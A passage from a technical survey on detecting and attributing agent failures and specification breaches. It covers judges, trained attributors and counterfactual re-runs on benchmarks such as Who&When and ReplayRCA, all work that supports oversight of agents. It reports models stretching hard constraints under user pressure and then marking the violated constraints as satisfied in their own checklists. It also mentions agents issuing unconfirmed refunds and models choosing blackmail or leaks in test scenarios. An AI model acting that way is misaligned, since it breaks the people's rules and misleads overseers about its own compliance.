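A judge that reads a whole run knows how it ended, and it can read the ending back into earlier turns. After seeing the refund at step 3, a judge might call the plan at step 2 the breach, even though the plan broke no clause. To prevent this, an investigator can cut the transcript after each step and ask whether the agent has broken the clause so far. If $J_c$ is the judge's verdict, with 1 meaning broken, the estimated breach step is

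$$\hat{b}_c = \min\{k : J_c(\tau_{1:k}) = 1\}.$$

In Kruthof (2026), *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, models received research briefs with five to eight hard constraints each and wrote a proposal at every turn, while scripted user messages pushed them with requests such as "Make it more novel". The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, scored turns 1 to 5, each time seeing the transcript only up to that turn. This turn-by-turn scoring covered two models, with 38 runs per model under each style of prompting. A run counted as non-compliant if the judge found any hard constraint stretched or violated.

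Under pressure, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was non-compliant in 16 of 38 runs (42.1%) at turn 1, 30 (78.9%) at turn 2 and 33 (86.8%) at turn 5. At least 14 runs therefore went from compliant to non-compliant between the first two turns. GPT-5.4's non-compliance rate never exceeded 21.1% under the same pressure. When the user only wrote "Continue.", neither model's adherence dropped at turn 2. A score for the final proposal alone would not have shown how early the change came or how many runs were non-compliant from the start.

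Simply asking a model where a run went wrong is risky. For example, a separate GPT-5.4 auditor reported exactly three drift events in every pressure run, including runs it did not classify as drifting, so Kruthof discarded the event count as uninformative.

The percentages depend heavily on what counts as a breach and on who judges. Across all seven models in the study, Opus rated 91.1% of the non-compliant final proposals in pressure runs as stretching a constraint rather than violating it outright. Under the same pressure, 76.3% of Flash-Lite's final proposals were non-compliant according to Opus and 96.1% according to GPT-5.4. A stricter judge will tend to place the breach earlier, because a single adverse verdict sets $\hat{b}_c$. In one comparison, human raters were stricter than the model judge, marking 27 of 486 constraints as violated while the judge marked none.

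The experiment also involved writing proposals rather than using tools. It did not compare truncated transcripts with full ones, so it doesn't show how much hindsight would have changed the judge's answers. The argument for truncation depends on the reasoning about the refund run.

Truncation doesn't suit every kind of clause. A judge that sees an unfinished run may report a duty as neglected when the agent still has time to perform it, so the prompt should explain that the run may continue. The judge may also need evidence from later steps to recognise a false statement. Suppose an agent tells a customer at step 4 that a parcel is lost, and a tracking record retrieved at step 7 shows that it had already arrived. A sensible approach is to give the judge the established facts from the whole run, but only the agent's behaviour up to the step in question.

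Judging every step of a long run takes many calls. Later steps don't cancel a forbidden action, so once the answer to "has the agent broken the clause so far?" is yes, it should stay yes. An investigator can therefore use binary search, asking the question at the midpoint of the remaining steps and discarding half of them each time. This takes about six verdicts for a run of forty steps, but one wrong verdict sends the search into the wrong half.

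### Detecting a breach, then confirming it

An alternative is to judge each call separately and then recheck anything suspicious. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a guard, a model that checks another agent's tool calls against a policy. The guard was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for ten rounds on generated examples. They tested it on VIOLA, a benchmark of recorded multi-agent runs, using 114 runs that contained 1,709 calls.

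In the detection pass, the guard examines each recorded call. It must quote the policy clause and the evidence for each suspected violation, and a simple program checks that the quoted text appears in the input. This check catches invented quotations but not bad reasoning about real ones. In the confirmation pass, the same model reviews each suspicion and is supposed to drop those that rest on optional instructions, on rules that don't apply to that agent, or on evidence that actually satisfies the rule. If any suspicion survives, the whole run counts as violating.

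| Actual label of the run | Guard reported a violation | Guard reported none |
|---|---|---|
| Violating (96 runs) | 78 | 18 |
| Compliant (18 runs) | 12 | 6 |

The guard missed 18 of the 96 violating runs and wrongly flagged 12 of the 18 compliant ones, so it classified 84 of the 114 runs (74%) correctly. Flagging every run would have been correct 84% of the time, because so few runs were compliant, but it would have wrongly flagged all 18 compliant runs.

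Run length explains part of the false-alarm problem. A run contains about 15 calls, and one confirmed false alarm is enough to flag it. If the guard wrongly flags each compliant call independently with probability $p$, the chance of flagging a compliant run of $n$ calls is $1-(1-p)^n$. With $n = 15$, a 7% rate per call would produce a false alarm in about two thirds of compliant runs. The calls in a real run aren't independent, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why a guard that seems accurate on single calls can wrongly flag many long runs.

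The guard did much better on Shang and colleagues' own test, where it let a violating call through in about 8% of violating cases and blocked about 7% of compliant ones. Every violation in that test could be recognised from a single call. VIOLA runs can require the guard to notice a missing step, which may partly explain the difference, though the two evaluations also differ in other ways.

The VIOLA result is weaker evidence about locating breaches than it appears in the table. VIOLA labels whole runs, so nobody checked whether the guard had flagged the right call. Flagging a compliant call in a violating run counts as a success, so at most 78 breaches were correctly located. Shang and colleagues also developed the procedure on half of the runs in the result, and 18 compliant runs are too few for a precise false-alarm rate. An investigator could use the method to list calls for a person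 to read, but the evidence doesn't support accepting its output as a finding.

### Why the model got there

Correctly locating a breach doesn't explain why the model broke the clause. To test whether the models in his runs had forgotten their constraints, Kruthof asked each one, in a separate copy of the conversation, to restate the brief after each of the first five turns. The last of these restatements were 97.3% accurate on average, so forgetting was not the explanation. The test could not distinguish between other explanations, such as a tendency to prioritize the user's latest request over the original brief.

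The models' own accounts were little help. In runs by five of the models, the judge found 282 cases of a stretched or violated constraint. In 229 of these cases, the model had listed the constraint in its closing checklist. It marked the constraint as satisfied in 223 cases and as unmet in none.

One mistake can also produce several breaches. Sharma and colleagues give the example of an agent that invents a value for a tool argument. The invented value can break an argument rule, take the run off its expected plan and leave the database in the wrong state. Three evaluators would then report the same mistake as separate problems, possibly at different steps.

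In the refund run, the call at step 3 would look the same whether the agent had followed the note in the order record, misunderstood the shop's rule, or taken the complaint as permission. The breach step is step 3 in all three cases, but each case needs a different fix. Telling them apart requires judging the earlier steps, which is why many researchers ask a language model to name the decisive step instead.

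## Asking a language model which step was decisive

The way to look for a decisive step that takes the least effort is to give a judge the transcript and ask which step was decisive. This question is harder to answer than where the agent broke the clause, because the transcript records only what the agent did, while the decisive step depends on what would have happened if the agent had done something else. In the refund run, the judge has to recognize that the plan at step 2 was wrong and infer that a better plan would have led the agent to ask the customer.

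In 2025, Zhang, Yin and colleagues used their Who&When logs to pose this task for failed runs. Much of the later work uses those logs or borrows their definition of a decisive error.

### Reading the log whole, in order or by halves

Who&When compares three procedures. In the *all-at-once* procedure, the judge reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the *step-by-step* procedure, it reads the log one step at a time, with the earlier steps in view, and stops at the first step it labels as containing the decisive mistake. In *binary search*, it chooses which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step is left.

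The costs differ a lot on long runs. Suppose each of $n$ steps adds one unit of text and the judge stops at step $t$. Then the amount it reads is roughly

$$\text{all at once: } n, \qquad \text{step by step: } \frac{t(t+1)}{2}, \qquad \text{binary search: less than } 2n.$$

Suppose a run has forty steps and the mistake is at step 30. If reading one step counts as one unit, a model that reads the whole log once uses 40 units. A model that checks the steps in order, rereading the log so far each time, uses 465 units by the time it reaches the mistake. Binary search, which halves the section to be read each time, uses fewer than 80. Most of the 465 units come from rereading, and a server can reduce that computation by caching the text it has already processed.

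A judge that reads the whole refund run may name step 3 because the refund stands out most. Judging each step before reading the next avoids this hindsight, but the judge has to recognise the mistake before any harm appears. If it accepts the note in the order record as a real approval, it will let the plan at step 2 pass. It can also stop too soon at a harmless oddity, because a long run contains many of them.

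Binary search works less well for finding the decisive step than for finding the breach step, because splitting the trajectory can separate the mistake from the evidence that it was a mistake. If the judge splits the refund run in the middle, the plan at step 2 falls in the first half, and the refund and the false message fall in the second. A judge that chooses the second half can no longer select the plan as the decisive step.

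The best accuracy in 2025 was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the decisive step, and some methods did worse than chance. The agent figure matters little for the refund run, which has only one agent.

Newer models do better, but by less than their progress elsewhere might suggest. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) tested the first two procedures with several 2026 models on 124 Who&When logs from algorithm-generated systems and 58 from hand-built ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna found the labelled step in 27% of the algorithm-generated group and 18% of the hand-built group when it read the whole log at once, and in 32% and 19% when it read step by step. Always naming the first step would have scored 16% and 2%. Luna was not OpenAI's strongest model, so these figures are not an upper limit.

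Binary search gives erratic results. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was the best of the three procedures for GPT-4o on the algorithm-assembled systems (22%) and the worst on the handcrafted ones (5%). On another benchmark, CORRECT-Error, GPT-4o scored 10% with binary search while a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 60%. The labels in that dataset may happen to fall on the steps the Qwen model tends to pick, since it is unlikely to be six times better at diagnosis.

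More elaborate prompting helps somewhat. CHIEF has a model build a graph of causes from the log and trace it backwards. It reached 40% and 24% in Jin and colleagues' tests with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues ran it with the small Qwen model and measured only 3% on the handcrafted systems, so the procedure can't be judged apart from the model running it. For logs too long for a model to read at once, *SAFARI* describes a judge with tools for searching the log and reading parts of it.

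### Where the correct answers come from

All these percentages measure agreement with a label, and researchers produce the labels in several ways.

The oldest method is to have people read the log. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) follows the Who&When practice, in which annotators get the task, the full failed run and the outcome, and look for the earliest step that directly caused the failure. They reason about what a correction would have changed, without having to make the correction. Because the runs are long, averaging 29 steps in one subset and 120 in the other, the annotators also see suggested answers from GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. These suggestions save effort but may bias the labels toward those models' answers. A judge from one of the same model families could then score well by making the same mistakes.

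People can probably agree more easily on whether a step is correct than on whether it is decisive. *CatchBench* (2026) describes a dataset, AgentProcessBench, whose annotators marked 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or incorrect and agreed 89.1% of the time. Picking the decisive step also requires choosing among the incorrect ones, and a run may contain several.

Another way to find the decisive step is to correct the agent's actions and rerun it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *AgenTracer*, use this method, called counterfactual replay, to label failed runs. They replace actions until the run succeeds, and the decisive step is the earliest one whose replacement rescues the run. This matches the definition much better than a reader's opinion does, but anyone labelling runs this way must guard against two errors. First, an agent that fails a task once may succeed on a second try, so replacing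 an action that didn't cause the failure can appear to rescue the run by luck. Second, the replacement can give away too much. If the corrected first action contains the answer to the task, the run will succeed wherever the real mistake was.

The third way, used by Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) in *Who&When Pro*, is to replay a successful run exactly up to some step, inject one error there and let the agent continue to a failure. They built 12,326 failed runs this way, based on 26 existing benchmarks and covering text, images and video. There are strong grounds for labeling the injected step as decisive, because the original run shows that nothing before it prevented success, and the action the agent originally took at that step is a correction known to work.

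None of these sets was made for specification violations, but *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) comes closer because its labels cover unsafe actions. Annotators identify the behaviour to be explained, then mark the part of the run mainly responsible for it. For some unsafe actions, they also mark a chain of attack and execution. In the refund run, such a chain could connect the note, the plan and the refund call, which would be more useful to an investigator than a single step number.

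A judge's score also depends on where the labelled steps fall in the run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) looked at failed customer-service runs in which always naming the last step was right 88% of the time in the airline domain and 96% in retail. Some of those runs consisted of a single action, but even without them the labelled step was nearly always at the end. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) used re-running to locate the decisive step in 47 attempts at writing software patches. The median decisive step came 28% of the way through, and the decisive step was never the last one. A judge that tends to blame late steps would score very well on the first set and poorly on the second.

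### Whether injected errors resemble natural ones

Injecting errors produces many labels with little effort, but *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that the injected errors often don't look like those agents make on their own.

Many agent errors should be detectable only by comparing steps. In one Who&When Pro run, ALFAgent, an agent playing a household text game, says a book is ready to be placed, though an earlier step recorded that the book was not there. Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier that scores each step by its words, without seeing the task or any other step, so it could not make that comparison. It still picked the injected step in all 311 ALFAgent runs. When given only the agent's written reasoning, it was also right in 95.2% of 3,276 runs of another system, smolagents.

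When Xu and Gao deleted recurring phrases such as "repetitive loop" from the ALFAgent runs, the classifier's accuracy fell only to 98.4%, so it was not relying on those phrases. It gave its largest weights to ordinary words like "already" and "now". Who&When Pro creates an error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step, and an agent told to make a mistake may write differently from one that makes a mistake on its own. The injected text may also state the mistake plainly enough for a careful reader to catch it. Xu and Gao's tests can't distinguish between these explanations.

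The AFTraj benchmark allows a more direct comparison because it contains both injected failures (108) and natural ones (55). Each method had to raise an alarm at the right step while reading the run in order.

| Method | Injected errors | Natural errors | All 163 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier reading the current step's words | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| Classifier reading Qwen3-8B's internal states | 77.8% | 30.9% | 62.0% |
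| GPT-4.1, not trained for the task | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, not trained for the task | 63.9% | 54.5% | 60.7% |

The word classifier and GPT-4.1 tie overall, but the classifier is much better on injected errors and much worse on natural ones. Some of this difference may come from the subject matter, since every coding failure in the set was injected. When Xu and Gao looked only at 68 failures from agentic tasks, the classifier's gap between injected and natural errors shrank from 46 points to 12.5, and the interval around it included zero. In a larger test within the same domain, the words of a step still helped to locate injected errors but not natural ones. It seems safest not to assume that accuracy on injected errors carries over to natural ones.

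Anyone building a test set for specification violations will face the same problem. They could take a run in which the support agent asked for confirmation and inject an instruction to refund without asking, but the resulting plan might read quite differently from one written by an agent that had relied on a note in the order record.

### How judges do on Who&When Pro

Judges score much higher on Who&When Pro than on the original logs, and their scores depend heavily on how they read the logs. Jin and colleagues measured the following on 1,251 text runs from Who&When Pro.

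| Judge | All at once | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21.1% | 60.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26.0% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.3% | 63.6% |

Picking a step at random was right in 25.7% of runs, so two of the three judges gained little or nothing from reading the whole log. Reading in order probably helps because, in the runs Liu and colleagues made, every step before the injected error comes from a run that succeeded. The first step that looks wrong is therefore likely to be the right answer. A natural run may contain several harmless mistakes before the decisive one, and a judge reading in order would then stop too soon. On the original Who&When logs, reading in order improved Luna's score by no more than five points.

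Judges also depend heavily on the agent's written reasoning. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found the ALFAgent error in 56% to 59% of runs, and each model's rate fell by more than 40 percentage points when Xu and Gao removed the reasoning. In many deployments, an outside investigator sees only messages and tool calls. Without the plan at step 2, the log of the refund run would show the judge only a look-up followed by a refund.

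Rewording the error step hardly affected GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5, so these judges do not seem to rely on the peculiar phrasing that the word classifier exploits. On video runs, GPT-4.1 averaged 59.8% across two systems, below the 63.3% from always guessing the last step.

### Models trained to find the step

Several groups have trained or built systems specifically for this task, usually with small open models. AgenTracer-8B is a language model trained by reinforcement learning on TracerTraj, a collection of failures labelled by the replay method described above and by injecting faults. It reportedly beat large commercial models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on Who&When by up to 18.18%. Feeding its diagnoses back to two existing multi-agent systems also improved their performance by 4.8% to 14.2%. That is useful to developers, but a system can do better on a second attempt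 even when the criticism it receives names the wrong step.

ReCast does not ask a model for an opinion at all. It passes the log through a frozen Qwen model with 27 billion parameters and records its *hidden states*, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. For each step, ReCast averages these numbers and keeps those from eight of the model's 64 layers, chosen because they best separated decisive steps from others in the training data. It also measures how far each step departs from the average step in successful runs. A small network then reads the sequence of steps and gives each a score $\alpha_t$. One part of its training raises the probability

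$$P(t^*) = \frac{\exp(\alpha_{t^*})}{\sum_{t=1}^{n} \exp(\alpha_t)}$$

assigned to the labelled step $t^*$. Other parts push the representation of that step away from those of the remaining steps. The training data for its Who&When result, ReCast-2K, contains 1,496 failed runs and 1,044 successful ones.

SOAP, a method from Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, needs no step labels, only runs known to have failed. It uses an open model's hidden states to turn each step into a list of numbers, then finds the patterns that most steps share. Since most steps in a failed run are ordinary, SOAP gives a high error score $S_i$ to a step that poorly fits a selected range of those patterns.

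The step that looks worst is often a consequence of the mistake. In one Who&When run, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12, lands on an irrelevant page and spends the following steps trying to recover. SOAP therefore passes part of each later step's score back to the steps it drew on:

$$\tilde{S}_i = S_i + \gamma B_i,$$

where $B_i$ is a weighted average of the scores of later steps and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much they count. The weights come from the model's *attention*, a measure of how much it uses one part of a text when processing another. If the refund call at step 3 looked strange and drew mainly on the plan, step 2 would inherit some of its score. SOAP is not entirely free of labels, though. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues chose its settings using labels on a fifth of the runs.

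The following results are for the exact step on Who&When.

| Method | Step-attribution training data | Algorithm-assembled systems | Handcrafted systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | None | 32.0% | 19.0% |
| AgenTracer-8B | Replayed and injected failures | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| ReCast | 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs | 45.4% | 33.3% |
| SOAP with Qwen3.5-9B | Failed Who&When runs without step labels | 47.6% | 34.5% |

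SOAP's lead over ReCast is weak evidence that it is the better method. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested SOAP on half of each group, which leaves about 29 handcrafted runs, so a single run changes the score by more than three percentage points. Their reference runs also came from Who&When, while ReCast was trained on a separate collection. The AgenTracer figures come from its developers, because the model is not publicly available.

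A different approach uses a signal left over from ordinary training. Developers commonly improve a model by reinforcement learning, starting from a reference version. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, compare how probable the two versions find the same text:

$$\mathrm{PA}(s, a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{trained}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}.$$

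Here $s$ is the context, $a$ is the next token and $\beta$ reflects how strongly training held the model close to its reference. The score for a step combines the values of its tokens. If training made the agent's plan five times less probable and $\beta = 1$, the score is $\log(1/5) \approx -1.6$, meaning training discouraged the plan. Oh and colleagues prove that for an optimally trained model this ratio equals the *advantage*, which is how much better the action is than the model's average action from that state. Real models are not optimally trained, so in practice the ratio only approximates the advantage.

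The method needs no attribution data, only the two versions of a model. Oh and colleagues report that its step accuracy on Who&When is close to that of a method trained for the task. The method may transfer badly to violations. If the training rewarded finished tasks and never checked for confirmation, a plan to refund immediately could get a high score because it finishes the task quickly.

High scores from trained attributors are suspect when the training and test data come from the same source. In ALFAgent, the injection process happened to leave no written reasoning after the error, so the last step with reasoning was the right answer in 310 of 311 runs. Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small Qwen models on labels from these runs. The models scored between 99.7% and 100%, about 41 points above GPT-4.1. When Xu and Gao filled the empty fields after the error with plausible reasoning, without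 moving the error, the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost about 98 points and the 8-billion-parameter model lost between 31 and 36. Untrained judges lost at most 9.

ReCast scored 91.4% on Who&When Pro after training on other runs from the same benchmark. More than half of the benchmark's text runs come from smolagents, where the word classifier alone was right 95% of the time, so that score doesn't show that ReCast compares steps. Its lower scores on Who&When are better evidence, because those runs come from a different source than its training runs.

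### Predicting what an edit would change

A language model can match a label without knowing what caused the behaviour. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether models know the cause, using a pipeline called CHIVE at Anthropic. CHIVE collects 30 responses from a model to each of a set of prompts, and an investigating model picks out unexpected behaviour. The investigating model then runs 5 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt in each and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, a function's misleading parameter names caused a model to make a coding error.

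A separate model, Claude Opus 4.8 in the main tests, then sees the transcript and one proposed edit, and gives the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer is the measured outcome rather than an annotator's opinion. For the refund run, the equivalent question would be whether the agent would still have planned the refund if the order record had contained no note.

Karvonen and colleagues gave some of the predictors tools that read the target model's internal activity. None of the three tools improved on reading the transcript, across two target models and three families of predictors. The tools' output usually contained descriptions of both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but these were mostly visible in the transcript, and the output almost never contained a claim that one caused the other. This need not conflict with ReCast's success with hidden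 states, because ReCast learned to reproduce labels, whereas the CHIVE predictors had to forecast the result of an experiment.

The result only compares predictors, so it doesn't establish that reading a transcript is reliable. The edits were also made to prompts, and most of the behaviours were simpler than a violation in a long run with tool calls. Training helped more than the tools did. Two Qwen models trained on CHIVE's experiments became much better at predicting whether removing a planted hint would change their answer, though their training had included no hints. Even so, Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone who can sample from the model can test the edit directly.

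### Turning a verdict into candidates to test

A judge that names the wrong step in two runs out of three can't settle who or what was responsible, but it can still shorten the search. On 85 runs from TraceElephant's Captain-Agent system, Jin and colleagues found that ReCast's first choice was right in 35.7% of cases, but its top five contained the labelled step in 78.0%. MASPrism, an earlier method based on a model's internal signals, ranked the labelled step first in only 18.8% of cases but included it in its top five in 75.3%.

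These runs were fairly short, so the lists are less impressive than they seem. A single random guess was right about 12.5% of the time, so five random guesses would include the labelled step in up to about 63% of runs. A list of five saves more effort on a run of a hundred steps, but a judge is also more likely to miss the step in a run that long.

The investigator should let the judge answer that no step was at fault. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* let its judges answer that there was no mistake. Who&When assumes that every log contains a decisive error by some agent, and ReCast considers only the model's own actions as candidates, so neither could select the note in the refund run's order record.

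It also helps to ask the judge for a correction with each candidate step, because an investigator can test a correction. For the refund run, a useful answer would be "step 2: ask the customer whether they want a refund" and "step 3: stop and ask before calling the refund tool". The investigator can then restore the run at both steps and test them, along with a few steps the judge did not name, to check whether the judge missed anything.

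## Re-running the agent from a saved step

Suppose a judge answers that the agent should have asked the customer at step 2 whether they wanted a refund. An investigator can test this by restarting the agent from step 2, replacing its plan with that question, and checking whether it still issues an unconfirmed refund. Because the agent might have asked anyway on a second attempt, the investigator needs to repeat the test and compare the results with runs without the correction.

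### The procedure

For a clause $c$, the investigator does the following.

1. Choose a candidate step $k$ and write down the change to test, such as a replacement output $a'_k$.
2. Restore the saved state $x_k$ and confirm that it matches the original.
3. Make that change and no other.
4. Let the same agent continue, with the same settings, until it finishes or reaches its step limit.
5. Score the whole run with $Y_c$.
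6. Repeat items 2 to 5 until there are $m$ runs.
7. Collect another $m$ runs in the same way, but put the agent's original output $a_k$ back at step $k$.
8. Subtract one violation rate from the other.

The runs from item 7 form the *unchanged arm*. They keep the original output at step $k$, and the model draws everything after it afresh. The measured effect of the change is

$$\hat{D}_k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} Y_c(\tau_j^{\text{unchanged}}) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} Y_c(\tau_j^{\text{changed}}).$$

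If the agent refunds without confirmation in nine of ten unchanged runs, but in only one of ten runs where it began by asking, the step's effect on the violation rate is 0.8. Someone has to simulate the customer's reply, but an unrealistic reply does less harm here than in a test of task success, because a well-behaved agent follows the clause whatever the customer says.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) is a benchmark built on this procedure. An agent works in the simulated back office of an online retailer, where it reads policies, looks up orders and issues refunds. A diagnosing model reads a failed run and names one step and one replacement action. The software restores the state by re-executing the recorded actions, and proceeds only if every tool result matches the record exactly. The original agent then continues five times from the replacement action and five times from its own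 action. Canale and Soulis score task success, but $Y_c$ could be scored instead.

Canale and Soulis kept only stable failures, in which the agent failed the task in at least two of three attempts and recovered at most one time in five when restarted at its first irreversible action. Across the 62 remaining failures, the average recovery rate at that point was 3.5%. But when they replayed the agent's own action at a randomly chosen step, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Many of those steps probably came before the agent went wrong, so restarting there gave it a new chance. Without this unchanged arm for comparison, an investigator could have attributed all of those recoveries to a repair.

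The unchanged arm also has to start at the same step as the corrected one. In one failed run, an agent worked out a customer's compensation for late deliveries, issued the refunds and sent an inadequate email at step 43. The diagnosing models proposed different corrections.

| Step | Replacement action | Successes after the change | Successes with the original action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Look up one of the orders | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
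| 34 | Look up a different order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 42 | Refund a different amount | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 43 | Send a better email (seven models) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Restarting at step 43 with the original action sends the bad email again. Restarting at step 42 with the original action repeats a refund and then lets the agent write a new email, which may be why it succeeded more often. The proposed correction at step 42 succeeded less often than repeating the refund. With only five runs per arm, the exact fractions are not very reliable.

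### Five things an investigator can change

| Change | In the refund run | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Draw the output again | The model writes a new plan at step 2 | Would the same model have acted differently from the same state? |
| Force an action | The agent asks the customer at step 2 | Would this correction have prevented the violation? |
| Replace a tool result | The order record comes back without the note | Did the note lead the model to break the clause? |
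| Edit the history | The plan disappears from the context before step 3 | Did the agent's own earlier text keep it on course for the violation? |
| Swap the model | Another model takes over at step 2 | Would another model have broken the clause in the same position? |

Resampling the agent's output finds the commitment step, and forcing the agent to take a specific action tests the decisive step. The results can differ because forcing the agent to ask a question may prevent a refund that it would issue in every resample. Replacing a tool result tests how the environment contributed to the violation, which a later section covers.

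A forced action should not give the agent a new instruction. Suppose the investigator inserts a user message saying "check with me before refunding anything". The agent would probably comply, but that would show only that it obeys users. The original run contained no such message, and the Model Spec gives user messages authority of their own. Canale and Soulis guard against a similar problem by discarding free-text fields, such as the stated reason for a refund, and shortening other text so that the diagnosing model can't pass advice to the agent.

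A correction that works may come after the decisive step, because later corrections can work too. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips the policy document at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40. Reading the policy at step 5 or refunding the right amount at step 40 could rescue the run, and their benchmark accepts either. To find the decisive step, an investigator has to keep testing earlier mistakes until correcting them no longer helps. It's also worth asking the judge for candidates more than once. When GPT-6 Luna read the same 62 failures twice, it chose the same step in only 74% of them.

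### When a re-run counts as a repair

Research systems differ in how much evidence they require before they call a step responsible. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) requires success in two out of three re-runs. The paper mainly uses Magentic-One, a multi-agent system in which an orchestrator plans the task and instructs other agents, such as a web-browsing agent. When the orchestrator gives up on a plan, it writes a new one, so a single log can contain several attempts with separate mistakes. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the Who&When logs and found the labelled step uncertain in 14, nine of which contained more than one attempt.

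DoVer therefore splits each failed log into attempts and tests a hypothesis about each. A language model names the suspected step and writes an edit, which is either a revised plan or a clearer instruction from the orchestrator to another agent. The system loads the checkpoint, inserts the edit and continues the run from there, repeating this three times per edit. A hypothesis is validated if at least two runs succeed. If fewer succeed, GPT-5 judges whether the agents carried out the edit in at least two runs. If they did, the hypothesis is partially validated when the runs got noticeably closer to the answer and refuted when they did not. If the agents carried out the edit in fewer than two runs, the result is inconclusive.

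| Tasks | Edits tested | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
| GAIA, from Who&When | 99 | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 35% | 13% | 24% | 29% |

The inconclusive category is a good idea, even though most of the harder cases fall into it. In one, DoVer told the browsing agent to jump to the foot of an article, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down a single page. That run's failure doesn't refute the diagnosis. Ma and colleagues later added the missing tool and better handling of PDF files, and DoVer's edits could then solve three cases that had been inconclusive. In the refund run, an investigator can avoid some of this ambiguity by forcing the agent to ask the customer the question, because the agent may ignore a forced plan to ask.

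DoVer's main experiments have no unchanged arm. Ma and colleagues did compare it with two methods that critique the finished run, neither of which rescued any of 26 failures. Those methods don't restart from the suspected step, so they can't show how often an unedited continuation would have succeeded. If that probability is $p$, an edit with no effect still passes the two-out-of-three rule with probability

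$$3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

With the 27.7% that Canale and Soulis measured at random steps, this comes to about 19%, more than the share of hypotheses DoVer validated on either of the harder sets. *Repair or Resample?* found that unguided re-runs repaired only 6.9% of failures, which would make it 1.4%. Neither figure comes from Magentic-One, so the true value for DoVer could be inside or outside that range. Because re-running alone can repair some failures, *Repairs for Whom?* (2026), on choosing repairs for failed agents, uses net gain over resampling as its objective.

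Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, set a lower bar. Their system doesn't ask a judge for suspects. It goes through every step of a failed run, has a language model propose three small corrections to each, and gives step $k$ a responsibility score of

$$\mathrm{CRS}(k) = \max_{i \in \{1,2,3\}} \mathbf{1}[\text{correction } i \text{ at step } k \text{ makes the run succeed}].$$

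This rule flags a step if even one corrected re-run succeeds. When later steps involve new random outputs from a model, it will flag many steps that were not at fault. Even if each re-run has only a 6.9% chance of success, three useless corrections to a step will produce at least one success 19% of the time, which flags about eight steps in a forty-step trajectory.

CausalFlow chooses the smallest correction that works. This is sensible for attribution because if changing one phrase reverses the outcome, the investigator learns which phrase mattered, whereas a complete rewrite of the step could be solving the whole task again. On a programming benchmark, CausalFlow repaired only 41% of failures, compared with 80% for a method that critiques and rewrites its own answers, but CausalFlow's edits were smaller. However, CausalFlow measures the size of an edit crudely, by counting how many words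 (strictly, tokens) stay in the same position. Changing "refund the order without confirmation" to "refund the order after confirmation" keeps four of the five words in place. Adding "never" at the front moves all of them, so a one-word addition counts as a total rewrite.

Bonagiri and colleagues report repairs for 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 43%. They re-executed corrected runs only on the programming benchmark, which accounts for 201 of the repairs. For the other 354, in arithmetic, web search and medical browsing, a model predicted whether the corrected run would succeed. Like a judge's opinion, this prediction was not tested by running the agent. The programming figures also contain an error, since the 523 passes and 488 failures add up to more than the 947 problems listed. The model that writes the corrections sees feedback about the failure, so some corrections may succeed by supplying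 the missing answer.

*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) targets silent failures, where the run finishes without signalling an error, as often happens with violations like the refund. The method diagnoses a candidate step, replays the run with a patch written for that diagnosis, and uses a change in the outcome as evidence when choosing its final answer. This could correct a poor first guess, but a replay that succeeded by chance would strengthen a wrong one. Canale and Soulis report that none of the earlier replay systems they reviewed, including CausalFlow and REFLECT, compared its results with those from replaying the original action at the same step.

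### Where the replacement comes from

Text that the model could have written itself may affect it more than text from elsewhere. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Thought Branches*, using the reasoning that some models write before they answer. In their scenarios, models sometimes chose to blackmail someone or to leak information as a whistleblower. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences into the reasoning that might discourage this, such as an expression of doubt or a mention of ethics. They wrote some by hand and took others from a different model, or from the same model's reasoning in another run. For comparison, they let the model continue many times from the chosen point and kept continuations that expressed the intended meaning.

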